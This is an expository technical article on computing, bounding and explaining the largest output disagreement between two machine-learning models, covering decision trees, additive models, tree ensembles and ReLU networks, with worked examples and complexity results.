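# Finding, bounding and explaining the largest disagreement between two neural networks

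## Setting up the comparison: two models, a measure and a set of inputs

Two neural networks built for the same task can agree closely on almost every input and still give very different outputs on a few. The maximum deviation between them is the largest difference in output over all the inputs they might receive. It matters most when a new network is about to replace a model that people already trust. The new network may be a retrained version of last year's, a copy compressed to fit on a phone, or a replacement for an older, simpler model.

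Suppose a team validates a network, then prunes it (deletes weights to make it smaller and faster), retrains the remaining weights and deploys the result. The deployed network is then different from the one the team validated. This is the motivating case in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024).

Another example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic is a lookup table that takes the distance, angles and speeds of an encounter and returns a score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, so developers explored neural networks as a replacement and arrived at an array of 45 small ones (*Reluplex*, 2017). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five arbitrarily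 chosen networks from this array with the tables state by state. The networks match the table on 92 to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of states where its advisory is a manoeuvre. Because "clear of conflict" states fill a large part of the table, a single accuracy figure for the whole table would hide the lower agreement on manoeuvres.

### The problem, and a small example

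Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the worry behind such cases into an optimisation problem. Write $f$ for the model under assessment and $f_0$ for the reference model, the one that represents expected or safe behaviour. Then find

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)).$$

Here $D$ is a function that turns two outputs into a number, the deviation, and $C$ is the certification set, the set of inputs searched for the worst case. Both models are already trained and stay fixed. The search looks for the largest deviation and the input that produces it, which Wei and colleagues consider equally useful in practice.

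Much of the work on comparing networks concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces each number $z$ with $\max(0, z)$. Since $\max(0, z)$ consists of two straight pieces, the network is linear on each of many regions of input space, with kinks where some $z$ changes sign.

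Two tiny ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 will serve as a running example:

$$f_0(x) = x$$

$$f(x) = x + 800\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.699) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.701)]$$

On this interval $x$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so $f_0$ needs one hidden unit and $f$ needs four. Up to $x = 0.699$, the three extra units output zero and the models are equal. The first extra unit then becomes active, and $f - f_0$ grows with slope 800 until it reaches 0.8 at $x = 0.7$. There the second unit becomes active with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the gap shrinks at the same rate and reaches zero at $x = 0.701$. From that point the third unit cancels the remaining slope, and the models are equal up to $x = 1$.

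With the absolute difference as $D$ and the interval $[0,1]$ as $C$, the maximum deviation is therefore 0.8, at $x = 0.7$, where $f$ outputs 1.5 and $f_0$ outputs 0.7. The mean absolute deviation over the interval is the area of a triangle 0.002 wide and 0.8 high, which is 0.0008, a thousandth of the maximum. Anyone can find this bump by plotting the two functions, but nobody can draw that plot for a network with a hundred inputs.

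### The reference model

The simplest reference model is a constant, such as the average prediction. The problem then reduces to finding how extreme the outputs of $f$ can get. A constant is usually not enough, and Wei and colleagues describe three other sources of reference models.

In some fields, the reference model can be an established formula. US lenders have credit scores, and doctors have the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk; thousands of practitioners have used such models for decades and know how they behave. In other fields, it can be a data-driven model that experts have inspected and accepted. Process engineers in semiconductor manufacturing, for instance, like decision trees, but accept one only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make physical sense. The remaining option is a model that has been in service for a while, such as last year's recommendation system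 at an online shop.

Medical devices belong under that last heading. According to Wei and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the maker of an updated device either to seek new approval or to show "substantial equivalence" to the approved one. They propose a small maximum deviation as evidence of equivalence. Makers can also describe changes ahead of time, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such plans for devices that contain AI. FDA slides list three parts of a plan: the modifications, the protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. A figure for the worst disagreement with the approved version would fit naturally into the impact assessment.

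When both models are neural networks, the reference is nearly always trusted because it has been in service, which is the weakest kind of trust. Years of operation show that the old network coped with the inputs that came up, but they show little about the inputs that never did, where a maximum is likely to sit. The comparison also misses any defect the two networks share. If the previous version of $f$ in the running example had the same bump at 0.7, the deviation between the two versions would be zero everywhere. Wei and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by choosing a reference that hides the problems of the model under assessment. They say that using more than one reference may help, and they suggest local references where no trustworthy global one exists. For example, no simple rule covers all of driving, but a car with an obstacle straight ahead should stop or turn.

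### The deviation measure

To compare two classifiers, Wei and colleagues apply $D$ to the scores behind the labels, such as predicted probabilities. Comparing the labels themselves would give a worst-case search an objective with only two values, "same" and "different".

Labels can miss a large deviation. Suppose each model in the running example answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.5. Around $x = 0.7$ both outputs are well above that threshold, so the labels agree on the entire interval while the scores differ by up to 0.8. Labels can also change when the scores move by only a few hundredths. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Rane (2026) converted image classifiers into 8-bit formats for phones and servers. The original ResNet 50 network labels one photograph a golden retriever, with probability 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel. A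 converted copy labels it a cocker spaniel, with 0.16 against 0.12 for golden retriever.

The verification literature calls two networks epsilon-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than a chosen number ε on every input in the set, and Top-1 equivalent if their highest-scoring class is always the same. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), epsilon-equivalence suits regression and Top-1 equivalence suits classification. Top-1 equivalence is reasonable when only the label has consequences. For example, if the highest-scoring class decides which way an aircraft turns to avoid another, the margin by which that class won doesn't matter. But ranking disagreements to look at the worst one first requires comparing scores.

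$D$ only has to be zero when the outputs are equal and never shrink as they move apart. Often it should also be symmetric, so that it favours neither model. The absolute difference and its powers meet all these requirements. For several classes, one can sum the differences over the classes. If a model may abstain and pass a case to a human, Wei and colleagues assign the abstention a fixed, intermediate deviation.

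The choice of scale for the scores can decide which input has the largest deviation. Suppose the reference gives a rare event a probability of 0.001 and the new model gives it 0.01, while for another event they give 0.5 and 0.6. On the probability scale, the deviation is 0.009 for the rare event and 0.1 for the other. On the log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the deviations are 2.3 and 0.4. Plain probabilities are therefore a poor choice where a tenfold error about a rare event would be serious.

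A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). A convenient measure of deviation between two such models is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured it on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Estimating that share from the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence required a conversion factor that varied fourfold across models and text collections. These results are averages over many tokens, so they do not bound the deviation at the worst token, but they show that average total variation roughly tracks how often the top token changes.

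### The certification set

Wei and colleagues want $C$ to contain every input that the model might conceivably meet. An input's probability plays no role once it is in the set. A body temperature of 27°C is very rare, but it belongs in the set for a medical model because severe hypothermia happens. $C$ may also extend beyond the training data, for example to women when all the training records came from men. The set is this broad because harmful outputs often come from inputs nobody anticipated. The drawback is that the maximum disagreement over the set may overstate the model's risk.

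For a table with a modest number of columns, $C$ can be the whole input space, each column running over its full range. For images this would be silly, since nearly all arrays of pixels are noise. The alternative is to take a set of real examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and put a ball of radius $r$ around each:

$$C = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{x : \lVert x - x_i \rVert_p \le r\}.$$

At $r = 0$ only the examples themselves remain. As $r$ grows, the balls eventually cover everything, and the maximum deviation never falls but can rise abruptly. Suppose the running example has three data points, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With $r = 0.04$, the ball around 0.75 stops at 0.71, just past the bump, and the maximum deviation is zero. With $r = 0.05$, that ball reaches 0.70 and the maximum deviation is 0.8. A reported maximum deviation is therefore close to meaningless without the radius.

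The inputs that maximise the disagreement also change as the radius grows. In a mortgage case study, Wei and colleagues compared a decision tree with an additive model (one that sums a separate curve for each feature) and looked for applicants whom the additive model rates much lower than the tree does. At a radius of 0.1, in standardised units, the worst-case loan-to-value ratio, property value and income had already reached the edge of the region in which the tree gives a single answer. The debt-to-income ratio reached it by a radius of 0.4.

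A set of inputs can include impossible inputs as well as unlikely ones. The Adult Income dataset, drawn from census records, has one column for sex and another for family role. If "wife" means a woman, no record can combine "male" with "wife", but a set that lets each column vary freely includes that combination, and the largest disagreement may occur there. Boxes and balls keep the algorithms simple but cannot exclude such combinations. Wei and colleagues leave constraints that would exclude them to later work.

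Sometimes $C$ is finite and small enough to check in full. Each ACAS Xu table, for example, covers nearly 90 million discretised encounter states, which a computer can enumerate. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses exhaustive enumeration for two related collision-avoidance systems, comparing the network with the correct advisory at every grid point and using a lookup table for the inputs that the network gets wrong. The guarantee doesn't extend to values between grid points, so it covers every measurement only if the surrounding system rounds measurements to the grid before the network receives them. Enumeration also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows, since twenty features with ten values each already make $10^{20}$ combinations.

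### Witnesses and upper bounds

Without enumerating $C$, we can still bound the maximum deviation from below with a witness or from above with a certified upper bound. A witness is an input from $C$ with a large deviation, which proves that the maximum is at least that large. In the running example, $x = 0.6995$ is a witness for 0.4. A witness may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by running both models on it and comparing their outputs. A certified upper bound is a number that the deviation provably never exceeds on $C$. Epsilon-equivalence is a claim about an upper bound, and no number of test inputs can establish it on a continuous set unless something else limits how the models behave between those inputs.

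A failed search for witnesses is easily mistaken for an upper bound. If a thousand inputs are drawn at random from $[0,1]$, the probability that they all miss the bump, making the two networks look identical, is about 0.135. An upper bound can also be valid but too loose to be useful. For example, bounding the three extra units of $f$ separately, as if each could take its extreme value regardless of the others, proves only that the deviation is at most 480.

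Suppose a team tolerates deviations up to 0.5. A witness above 0.5 proves that the models exceed this tolerance, and an upper bound below 0.5 proves that they stay within it. If the best witness is 0.4 and the best bound is 480, it remains unknown whether they do. For single decision trees and additive models, one can compute the maximum exactly, so the witness and the bound are equal. For neural networks, people often have neither. In pruning, for example, *SimCert* (2026) reports that measurements of lost accuracy are more common and that formal guarantees are lacking.

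If the input set includes impossible inputs, an upper bound on the disagreement still holds for the realistic ones, though it may be looser than necessary. But a witness that is itself impossible, such as a male wife, doesn't show how much the models disagree on realistic inputs, so the search has to continue.

### Average and worst-case disagreement

Most published comparisons of two models report an average, and the crudest is the difference in accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide to *predictive churn*, the share of inputs on which two models predict differently. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one classifier that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 91% of the time. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second is right wherever the first is, and on 19% if their errors never overlap. The 19% is the sum of the two error rates, which *On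 the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) derives as the general upper bound on churn.

Rane's conversions show the same thing with real networks. One 8-bit version of ResNet 50 lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on 7,854 images but changed 4.07% of the decisions. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The remaining changes, about a hundred by subtraction, were from one wrong answer to another.

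Churn is still an average, and it depends on where the test inputs come from. Rane also picked the 200 images on which the original network's top two classes had the closest scores, and compared them with 200 random images. One conversion changed the predicted class on 10 of the random images and 51 of the nearly tied ones. Testing on near-ties is an efficient way to detect that a conversion has changed something, but a poor way to look for large disagreements, because switching between two nearly tied classes may involve only a tiny change in scores.

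The maximum depends on which inputs $C$ contains, but not on how often each one occurs. It also can't be worked out from the average. If the bump in $f$ were half as wide and twice as high, the mean absolute deviation would stay at 0.0008 while the maximum would double to 1.6.

### What a large deviation means

A large deviation is a reason to look closer, but does not by itself show that the new model is at fault. Wei and colleagues say this explicitly and advise against treating the maximum deviation as another score to minimise when choosing a model. The investigations in their case studies reached very different conclusions.

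In the mortgage study, one group of worst cases consisted of applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 52%. The tree gave them a low probability of approval, while the additive model gave them a much higher one because it put a large weight on their request for preapproval. A lending expert might well agree with the tree. The largest disagreements in the opposite direction were among applicants to whom the tree assigned the same probability, 0.652. The additive model gave a lower probability to those with small incomes and loans as large as the property's value, which an expert might consider an improvement on the reference. A third kind of case appeared in the Adult Income data, where one model's output dipped for capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip looks like an artefact of training.

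US bank supervisors took the same view in 2011. Their guidance on model risk, in a copy from the deposit insurer FDIC (2024), told banks to investigate discrepancies between a model and a benchmark, but said that "differences do not necessarily indicate that the model is in error", since the benchmark is only another prediction. It also warned against taking too much comfort from a good match. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that text in April 2026. It mentions benchmarking against other models only briefly, as one possible check, and excludes generative and agentic AI.

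Anyone investigating a witness will want to know why the models disagree there. One can read the reason directly from a tree or an additive model. For networks, people use post hoc explanations, which are constructed after a model has been trained. One kind is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network either near one input (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global surrogate). A typical surrogate is a shallow decision tree trained on the network's outputs. Another kind is an attribution, which scores each input feature for its share in a particular output. For a linear model, an obvious score is the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's distance from some baseline value. There is no such obvious way to divide up a neural network's output, and attribution methods differ in how they do it.

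Neither kind is guaranteed to include the inputs where the two models disagree most. A straight line fitted to $f$ around $x = 0.2$ matches it exactly from 0 to 0.699 and has a mean error of 0.0008 over the whole interval, but it is wrong by 0.8 at the witness.

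## Trees and additive models: why the exact answer is cheap

A narrow spike like the one in the running example is easy to find in a decision tree. A tree divides the input space into a finite number of regions and has a single output in each, so checking every region will include one that is only 0.002 wide. An additive model can also have a spike, but only in the curve of a single feature, where a one-dimensional calculation can find it. Wei and colleagues used these two properties to develop procedures that compute the maximum deviation exactly.

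### Two decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with an interval for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical one.

Suppose $f$ has $L$ leaves and $f_0$ has $L_0$. The procedure is as follows.

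1. Take one leaf from each tree and intersect their boxes feature by feature. The overlap is another box, or it is empty if the two intervals for any feature fail to meet.
2. Check whether the overlap contains any input from the certification set $C$.
3. If it does, compute the deviation between the two leaf outputs. Both trees are constant on the overlap, so this one evaluation covers every input in it.
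4. Repeat for all pairs of leaves and keep the largest deviation.

In symbols, with $y_l$ and $y_{0m}$ for the leaf outputs and $E$ for the set of pairs that overlap inside $C$,

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) = \max_{(l,m) \in E} D(y_l, y_{0m}).$$

There are at most $L \times L_0$ pairs to check.

Take two invented trees that predict the probability of approving a mortgage. The reference $f_0$ outputs 0.9 if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is at most 50%, and 0.2 otherwise. The new tree $f$ outputs 0.95 if that ratio is at most 40%. Above 40%, it outputs 0.7 if the loan is at most 80% of the property's value and 0.3 if the loan is larger. With three leaves and two leaves there are six pairs, but one of them would need a debt-to-income ratio that is both at most 40% and above 50%. The other five overlap:

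| Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | $f_0$ | $f$ | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 40% | any | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| above 40%, at most 50% | at most 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| above 40%, at most 50% | above 80% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| above 50% | at most 80% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| above 50% | above 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The maximum deviation is 0.6, and every applicant with a debt-to-income ratio between 40% and 50% and a loan above 80% of the property's value reaches it. The table also shows that the trees disagree there because $f$ is stricter than $f_0$ about moderately indebted people who want large loans.

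The answer depends on $C$ here as well. If the lender never lends more than 80% of a property's value, two rows drop out and the maximum falls to 0.5. It now occurs for applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 50%, where $f$ is the more lenient tree.

Two trees with a thousand leaves each have at most a million pairs of leaves, which a laptop can check quickly. Extra features only make each overlap check slightly longer. If $C$ is a box, step 2 is one more intersection of boxes. If $C$ consists of balls around data points, measuring distance by the largest change in any single feature (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) is convenient because the balls are then cubes, which we can check one at a time.

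The same procedure works for rule lists, which are chains of if-then-else statements, as long as each condition concerns a single feature. It doesn't work for trees that test weighted sums of features, because their leaves aren't boxes.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model has the form

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)\Big),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature and $g$ is a link function. For probabilities, $g$ is usually the log-odds function, so the curves add up to the log-odds and $g^{-1}$ converts the total into a probability. Linear and logistic regression are special cases in which the curves for numerical features are straight lines.

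Suppose first that the reference is a tree. Within each leaf, $f_0$ has a constant output $y_0$. The output of $f$ never decreases as the sum of the curves increases, so its deviation from $y_0$ is largest where the sum is either largest or smallest. Finding the largest deviation therefore requires solving two optimisation problems per leaf, or $2L_0$ in total.

Each of these problems splits into one-dimensional ones if the set $S$ over which we maximise is a product, meaning that each feature has its own range $S_j$ whatever the values of the others. We can then choose the best value of each feature separately:

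$$\max_{x \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \max_{x_j \in S_j} f_j(x_j).$$

The smallest sum can be found in the same way, by minimizing each feature's term separately. If the term is a straight line, checking the two endpoints of the feature's range is enough. A step function requires checking each step, and a categorical feature requires checking each category. The total work is the sum of the work for each feature rather than the product.

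If the reference is additive too, the difference $f - f_0$ is itself an additive function, with curves $f_j - f_{0j}$. Suppose two linear models have the same constant term, and their weights on three features differ by 2, −3 and 0.5. Each feature runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the models is

$$f(x) - f_0(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5x_3.$$

It is largest at $(1, 0, 1)$, where it equals 2.5, and smallest at $(0, 1, 0)$, where it equals −3. The maximum deviation is therefore 3. With three features, we could also have tried all eight corners of the cube, since a linear function reaches its extremes at corners. With 30 features there are 1,073,741,824 corners, but handling each feature separately takes only 60 endpoint evaluations.

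This requires the link function to be increasing, as the usual ones (the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds) are. It also requires a model without interaction terms, which depend on two features at once. Wei and colleagues switched these off in their experiments.

The product shape of the set matters more in practice. Suppose that in the example above $x_2$ must always equal $x_1$. The difference then reduces to $-x_1 + 0.5x_3$, and the true maximum deviation is 1. The separated calculation still returns 3, because it combines $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 1$. This is a valid upper bound, but the point that gives it is not in the set. For a set that is not a product, Wei and colleagues suggest using the smallest box that contains it and accepting that the result may be too high. Linear models need only a convex set, because the problem is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers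 handle well.

When both models are additive, the deviation measure must also depend only on the difference between the two sums, so two logistic regressions have to be compared in log-odds. A log-odds gap of 2 is a probability gap of 0.46 between −1 and 1, but only 0.006 between 5 and 7. The input with the largest gap in log-odds may therefore not have the largest gap in probability, and Wei and colleagues leave the exact calculation on the probability scale to future work. The largest log-odds gap still gives an upper bound on the probability gap, because log-odds that differ by $\delta$ give probabilities at most $\tanh(\delta/4)$ apart. This problem doesn't arise when the reference model is a tree, because its output is constant in each leaf.

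For models that change at a limited rate within a few known regions, Wei and colleagues offer a better guarantee for black-box search but no exact answer.

### What the calculation found in mortgage and income data

Wei and colleagues tried these procedures on three public datasets. In each case the reference was a decision tree with eight leaves, and the deviation was the absolute difference between predicted probabilities. The certification set consisted of cubes around the test examples, with radii from zero to infinity.

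The mortgage study used 2018 US applications for conventional first mortgages on single-family main residences. It excluded demographic columns because lenders may not base decisions on them. The reference tree had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on approved and on denied applications) of 70.9%. The main model assessed was an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model with step-shaped curves, which scored about 72%.

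The additive model rates applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 52% much higher than the tree does. Among the actual test examples in this group, the worst case had a ratio of 55% and a loan of 74% of the property's value. Once the radius reached 0.2, the worst-case loan was at most about 32% of the property's value. Such a small loan is a good sign, and in the additive model it and the preapproval request offset the heavy debt. The conflict is therefore about lending policy, specifically whether other strengths can compensate for too much debt.

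The disagreements in the other direction show how crude the reference tree is for these applicants, since it gives them all a probability of 0.652. The worst test example was a Californian applicant with an income of $77,000 who wanted to borrow 95% of the value of a $415,000 property. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case was an applicant with an income of at most $28,500 who wanted to borrow slightly more than the value of a $120,000 property.

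In the Adult Income study, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the calculation drew attention to the suspicious dip in the additive model's curve for capital losses. For most radii, the largest deviation occurred in a leaf of the reference tree that gives married, well-educated people with high capital gains a probability of 0.996. The additive model gave the worst inputs in that leaf a much lower probability. In an additive model, each feature's contribution to the sum at the worst input is the height of its curve there, so one can rank the features without a separate explanation method. Capital loss ranked first. Its worst-case values were all below 80 at radii up to 0.6, but from 0.8 onwards they were inside the dip, between 1,598 and 1,759. A search confined to close neighbours of the test examples would not have found the dip.

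More generally, the test examples alone understated the disagreement. In the mortgage data, the maximum deviation of both the additive model and logistic regression was higher at every positive radius than at zero. It also jumped at a radius of 1, because categorical features can change once the radius reaches that size. Each category has its own column of zeros and ones, so switching category means moving a distance of 1.

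The larger sets allow strange inputs. Some of the worst cases in the income data included a female "husband", though the features involved contributed little to the deviation. In the third dataset, which covers Lending Club loans, the worst cases for logistic regression combined an annual income of $100 with a debt-to-income ratio of around 900%. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether these inputs violated the formulas that link income, debt ratio, interest rate and instalments.

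Logistic regression also had much larger maximum deviations than the additive model on the Lending Club data, probably because a straight line keeps rising or falling to the edge of the set, whereas the additive model's curves level off. On the income data, making the models more complex at first improved accuracy with at most a moderate rise in maximum deviation. Beyond a certain point, accuracy stopped improving while the maximum deviation kept growing.

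### Tree ensembles

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds them up. Wei and colleagues attribute the ease of the exact calculations to interpretability, and they do not regard ensembles as interpretable. But an ensemble still divides the input space into boxes, because its output depends only on which leaf an input reaches in each tree. Exact calculation is harder for an ensemble because there are so many combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, though most of these are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap.

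*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph to describe the possible combinations of leaves. The paper addresses whether a small change to an input could flip an ensemble's label, but the construction also works for deviations. Each leaf of each tree, including the reference tree, is a node, and two nodes are connected if their boxes overlap. A possible combination is then a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, with one node from each tree.

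This works because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. On each feature, the interval with the highest lower end overlaps the interval with the lowest upper end, so any value between those two ends lies in every interval. Choosing one such value for each feature gives a point in every box. Discs lack this property, since three of them can overlap in pairs and leave a gap in the middle.

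Checking every clique solves the problem exactly. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues show that the time grows no faster than the smaller of $n^K$ and $(2Kn)^d$. For two trees, this bound is at most $n^2$. With few features, the time remains manageable even for many trees. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

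The alternative is to build cliques one tree at a time and bound the total that each unfinished clique could still reach. Suppose the reference is always 0 and the ensemble adds two trees that split only on age. Tree A outputs 1 below 40 and 2 from 40 up. Tree B outputs 3 below 30 and 0 from 30 up. Adding each tree's largest output gives an upper bound of 5, but no input can reach it, because the person would have to be both at least 40 and under 30. Bounding the units of the tiny network separately gave 480 instead of 0.8 for the same reason.

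The search next fixes the leaf in tree A. If the age is 40 or more, tree B adds 0, for a total of 2. If the age is below 40, tree B can add at most 3, so the upper bound drops to 4. Choosing the leaf below 30 in tree B completes a clique with a total of exactly 4, and any 25-year-old is a witness. The other branch totals only 2, so the search can discard it and stop.

With more trees, the bound for an unfinished clique takes the best compatible leaf from each remaining tree without checking whether those leaves are compatible with each other, so it can be too high but never too low. The search can stop at any time and still bound the maximum. The best complete clique so far gives a lower bound, and the highest bound among the unfinished cliques gives an upper bound. For an absolute difference, one can run the search once for $f - f_0$ and once for $f_0 - f$.

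Wei and colleagues adapted this bounding method from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020). The original method maximises the difference between two models' outputs, so the reference can also be a tree ensemble, whose trees enter the sum with a minus sign.

Devos and colleagues tested their search on 2,160 randomly generated problems for each of four datasets. In each problem, the search had 30 seconds to find the largest output of a single ensemble of 25 to 500 trees. On three of the datasets, the gap between the lower and upper bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of problems; on the fourth, it was that small in 69%. Bounds that far apart, such as 0.4 and 0.8, would not show whether two models stay within a tolerance of 0.5.

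Wei and colleagues compared random forests of different sizes with the eight-leaf reference trees, stopping each search after two hours. As the number of trees grew, the upper bound fell on the income data but stayed at around 0.7 on the Lending Club data. They suggest that averaging over more trees may make a forest smoother. The upper bounds are valid for each forest, but a falling bound doesn't prove that the maximum disagreement fell, because the bound for a small forest may be looser. Proving a decrease would require a witness for the small forest whose disagreement exceeds the upper bound for the large one. Wei and colleagues report that complete cliques, which supply the witnesses, became harder to find as the forests grew. They did not release their proprietary code, so outsiders would have to reimplement the search to test whether the maximum falls.

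Later work shows that an exact comparison of two ensembles is often feasible despite the NP-completeness, at least for labels. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for deleting trees from an ensemble and reweighting the rest without changing any prediction. The method prunes the ensemble so that its labels stay the same on a finite list of inputs, then searches all possible inputs for one where the labels differ. For each pair of classes, it takes the inputs that the original ensemble puts in the first class and maximises the pruned ensemble's score for the second class minus its score for the first. If the maximum is positive, the method adds the input to the list and restarts the pruning. If no pair gives a positive maximum, the two ensembles assign the same label everywhere.

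With boosted ensembles of 1,000 trees, this took fewer than 200 rounds of checking and left about 79 trees on average. On one dataset with 16 features, though, the whole process took more than seven hours on a single processor core. The code is public. The guarantee covers only labels, so the reweighted ensemble's scores may be far from the original ones.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, attribute such successes to decades of improvements in solvers. Since the early 2000s, better software and hardware have together made the best solvers for this kind of problem between a thousand and a million times faster. Their survey also covers two follow-ups from 2026 that delete more trees by requiring equal labels on fewer inputs. The first requires them only on inputs that resemble the data. The second also requires the original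 ensemble to be confident in its prediction, which excludes near-ties.

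## Why the same computation is hard for neural networks

A ReLU network also divides its input space into regions, with one linear formula in each, so in principle the region-by-region procedure for trees would also work here. The procedure takes little computation for trees because a stored tree already lists its leaves. A network's regions have to be worked out from its weights, and a few dozen units can produce more than a million of them.

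### Counting the linear pieces

On the interval from 0 to 1, the network $f$ in the running example has kinks at 0.699, 0.7 and 0.701. It therefore consists of four linear pieces, with slopes 1, 801, −799 and 1, while $f_0$ is a single straight line. Their difference is linear on each piece, so it reaches its extremes at the ends of a piece. At the five endpoints 0, 0.699, 0.7, 0.701 and 1, the difference is 0, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, so the maximum deviation is exactly 0.8.

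*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that does the same for any ReLU network.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on where its weighted sum crosses zero. With one input this boundary is a point, with two it is a straight line, and with more it is a hyperplane. Together, the boundaries cut the input space into regions.
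2. Inside one of these regions, the outputs of the first layer are linear in the input, so each unit of the second layer also switches along a hyperplane there. Cut the region along those hyperplanes.
3. Continue through the remaining hidden layers.
4. In each final region the output is a linear function. Maximise it with a linear program.

We can compare two ReLU networks by placing them side by side and subtracting their outputs, which gives one larger ReLU network that computes $f - f_0$. The largest absolute difference is the larger of the maximum of $f - f_0$ and the maximum of $f_0 - f$.

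The trouble is the number of regions. A single hidden layer with $n$ units and $d$ inputs has at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

of them. For 100 units, that is 101 regions with one input, 5,051 with two and about 19 trillion with ten. Placing a second network of the same size next to the first multiplies the last figure by about 1,200. With $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, the number of regions is at most of order $n^{hd}$, so both the depth and the number of inputs appear in the exponent.

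Depth can have this effect even with one input. The function $t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. It needs two units and has two pieces. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies make a network of 40 units with 1,048,576 pieces. A decision tree with that many different outputs would need over a million leaves.

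These are worst cases, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that typical networks have far fewer regions. The paper proves an upper bound, far below the exponential maximum, on the expected number of regions in a deep network with freshly initialised weights. In its experiments the number also stayed low throughout training, even on memorisation tasks, where more regions would have helped. But there can still be too many regions to enumerate, and a low count doesn't limit the deviation. The network $f$ has only four pieces, and it differs from $f_0$ only on two of them, which together are 0.002 wide.

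Comparing two similar networks adds another difficulty. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, which splits the input set in much the same way, notes that the number of splits is usually far below the worst case, but that a second network adds more. If the second network is a copy with rounded weights, its kinks are slightly offset from the original's, so each pair of kinks encloses a sliver of input space. These slivers can double the work, and they are so thin that numerical errors in the linear programs become a problem. This method therefore doesn't benefit from the networks' similarity, although the methods in the next section do.

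### What the complexity results rule out

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid the enumeration for every pair of networks.

Deciding whether the deviation reaches ε anywhere in the certification set is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Here the proof is a witness, an input where the deviation reaches ε. *Geometric Path Enumeration* shows that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Proving epsilon-equivalence means showing that no witness exists, and this mirror-image problem is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve either problem quickly in every case.

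The computation is hard because a network's weights can encode logic puzzles. In the standard puzzle, 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. *Reluplex* used 3-SAT to show that verifying a single ReLU network is NP-complete. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact construction with one hidden layer and four units per clause.

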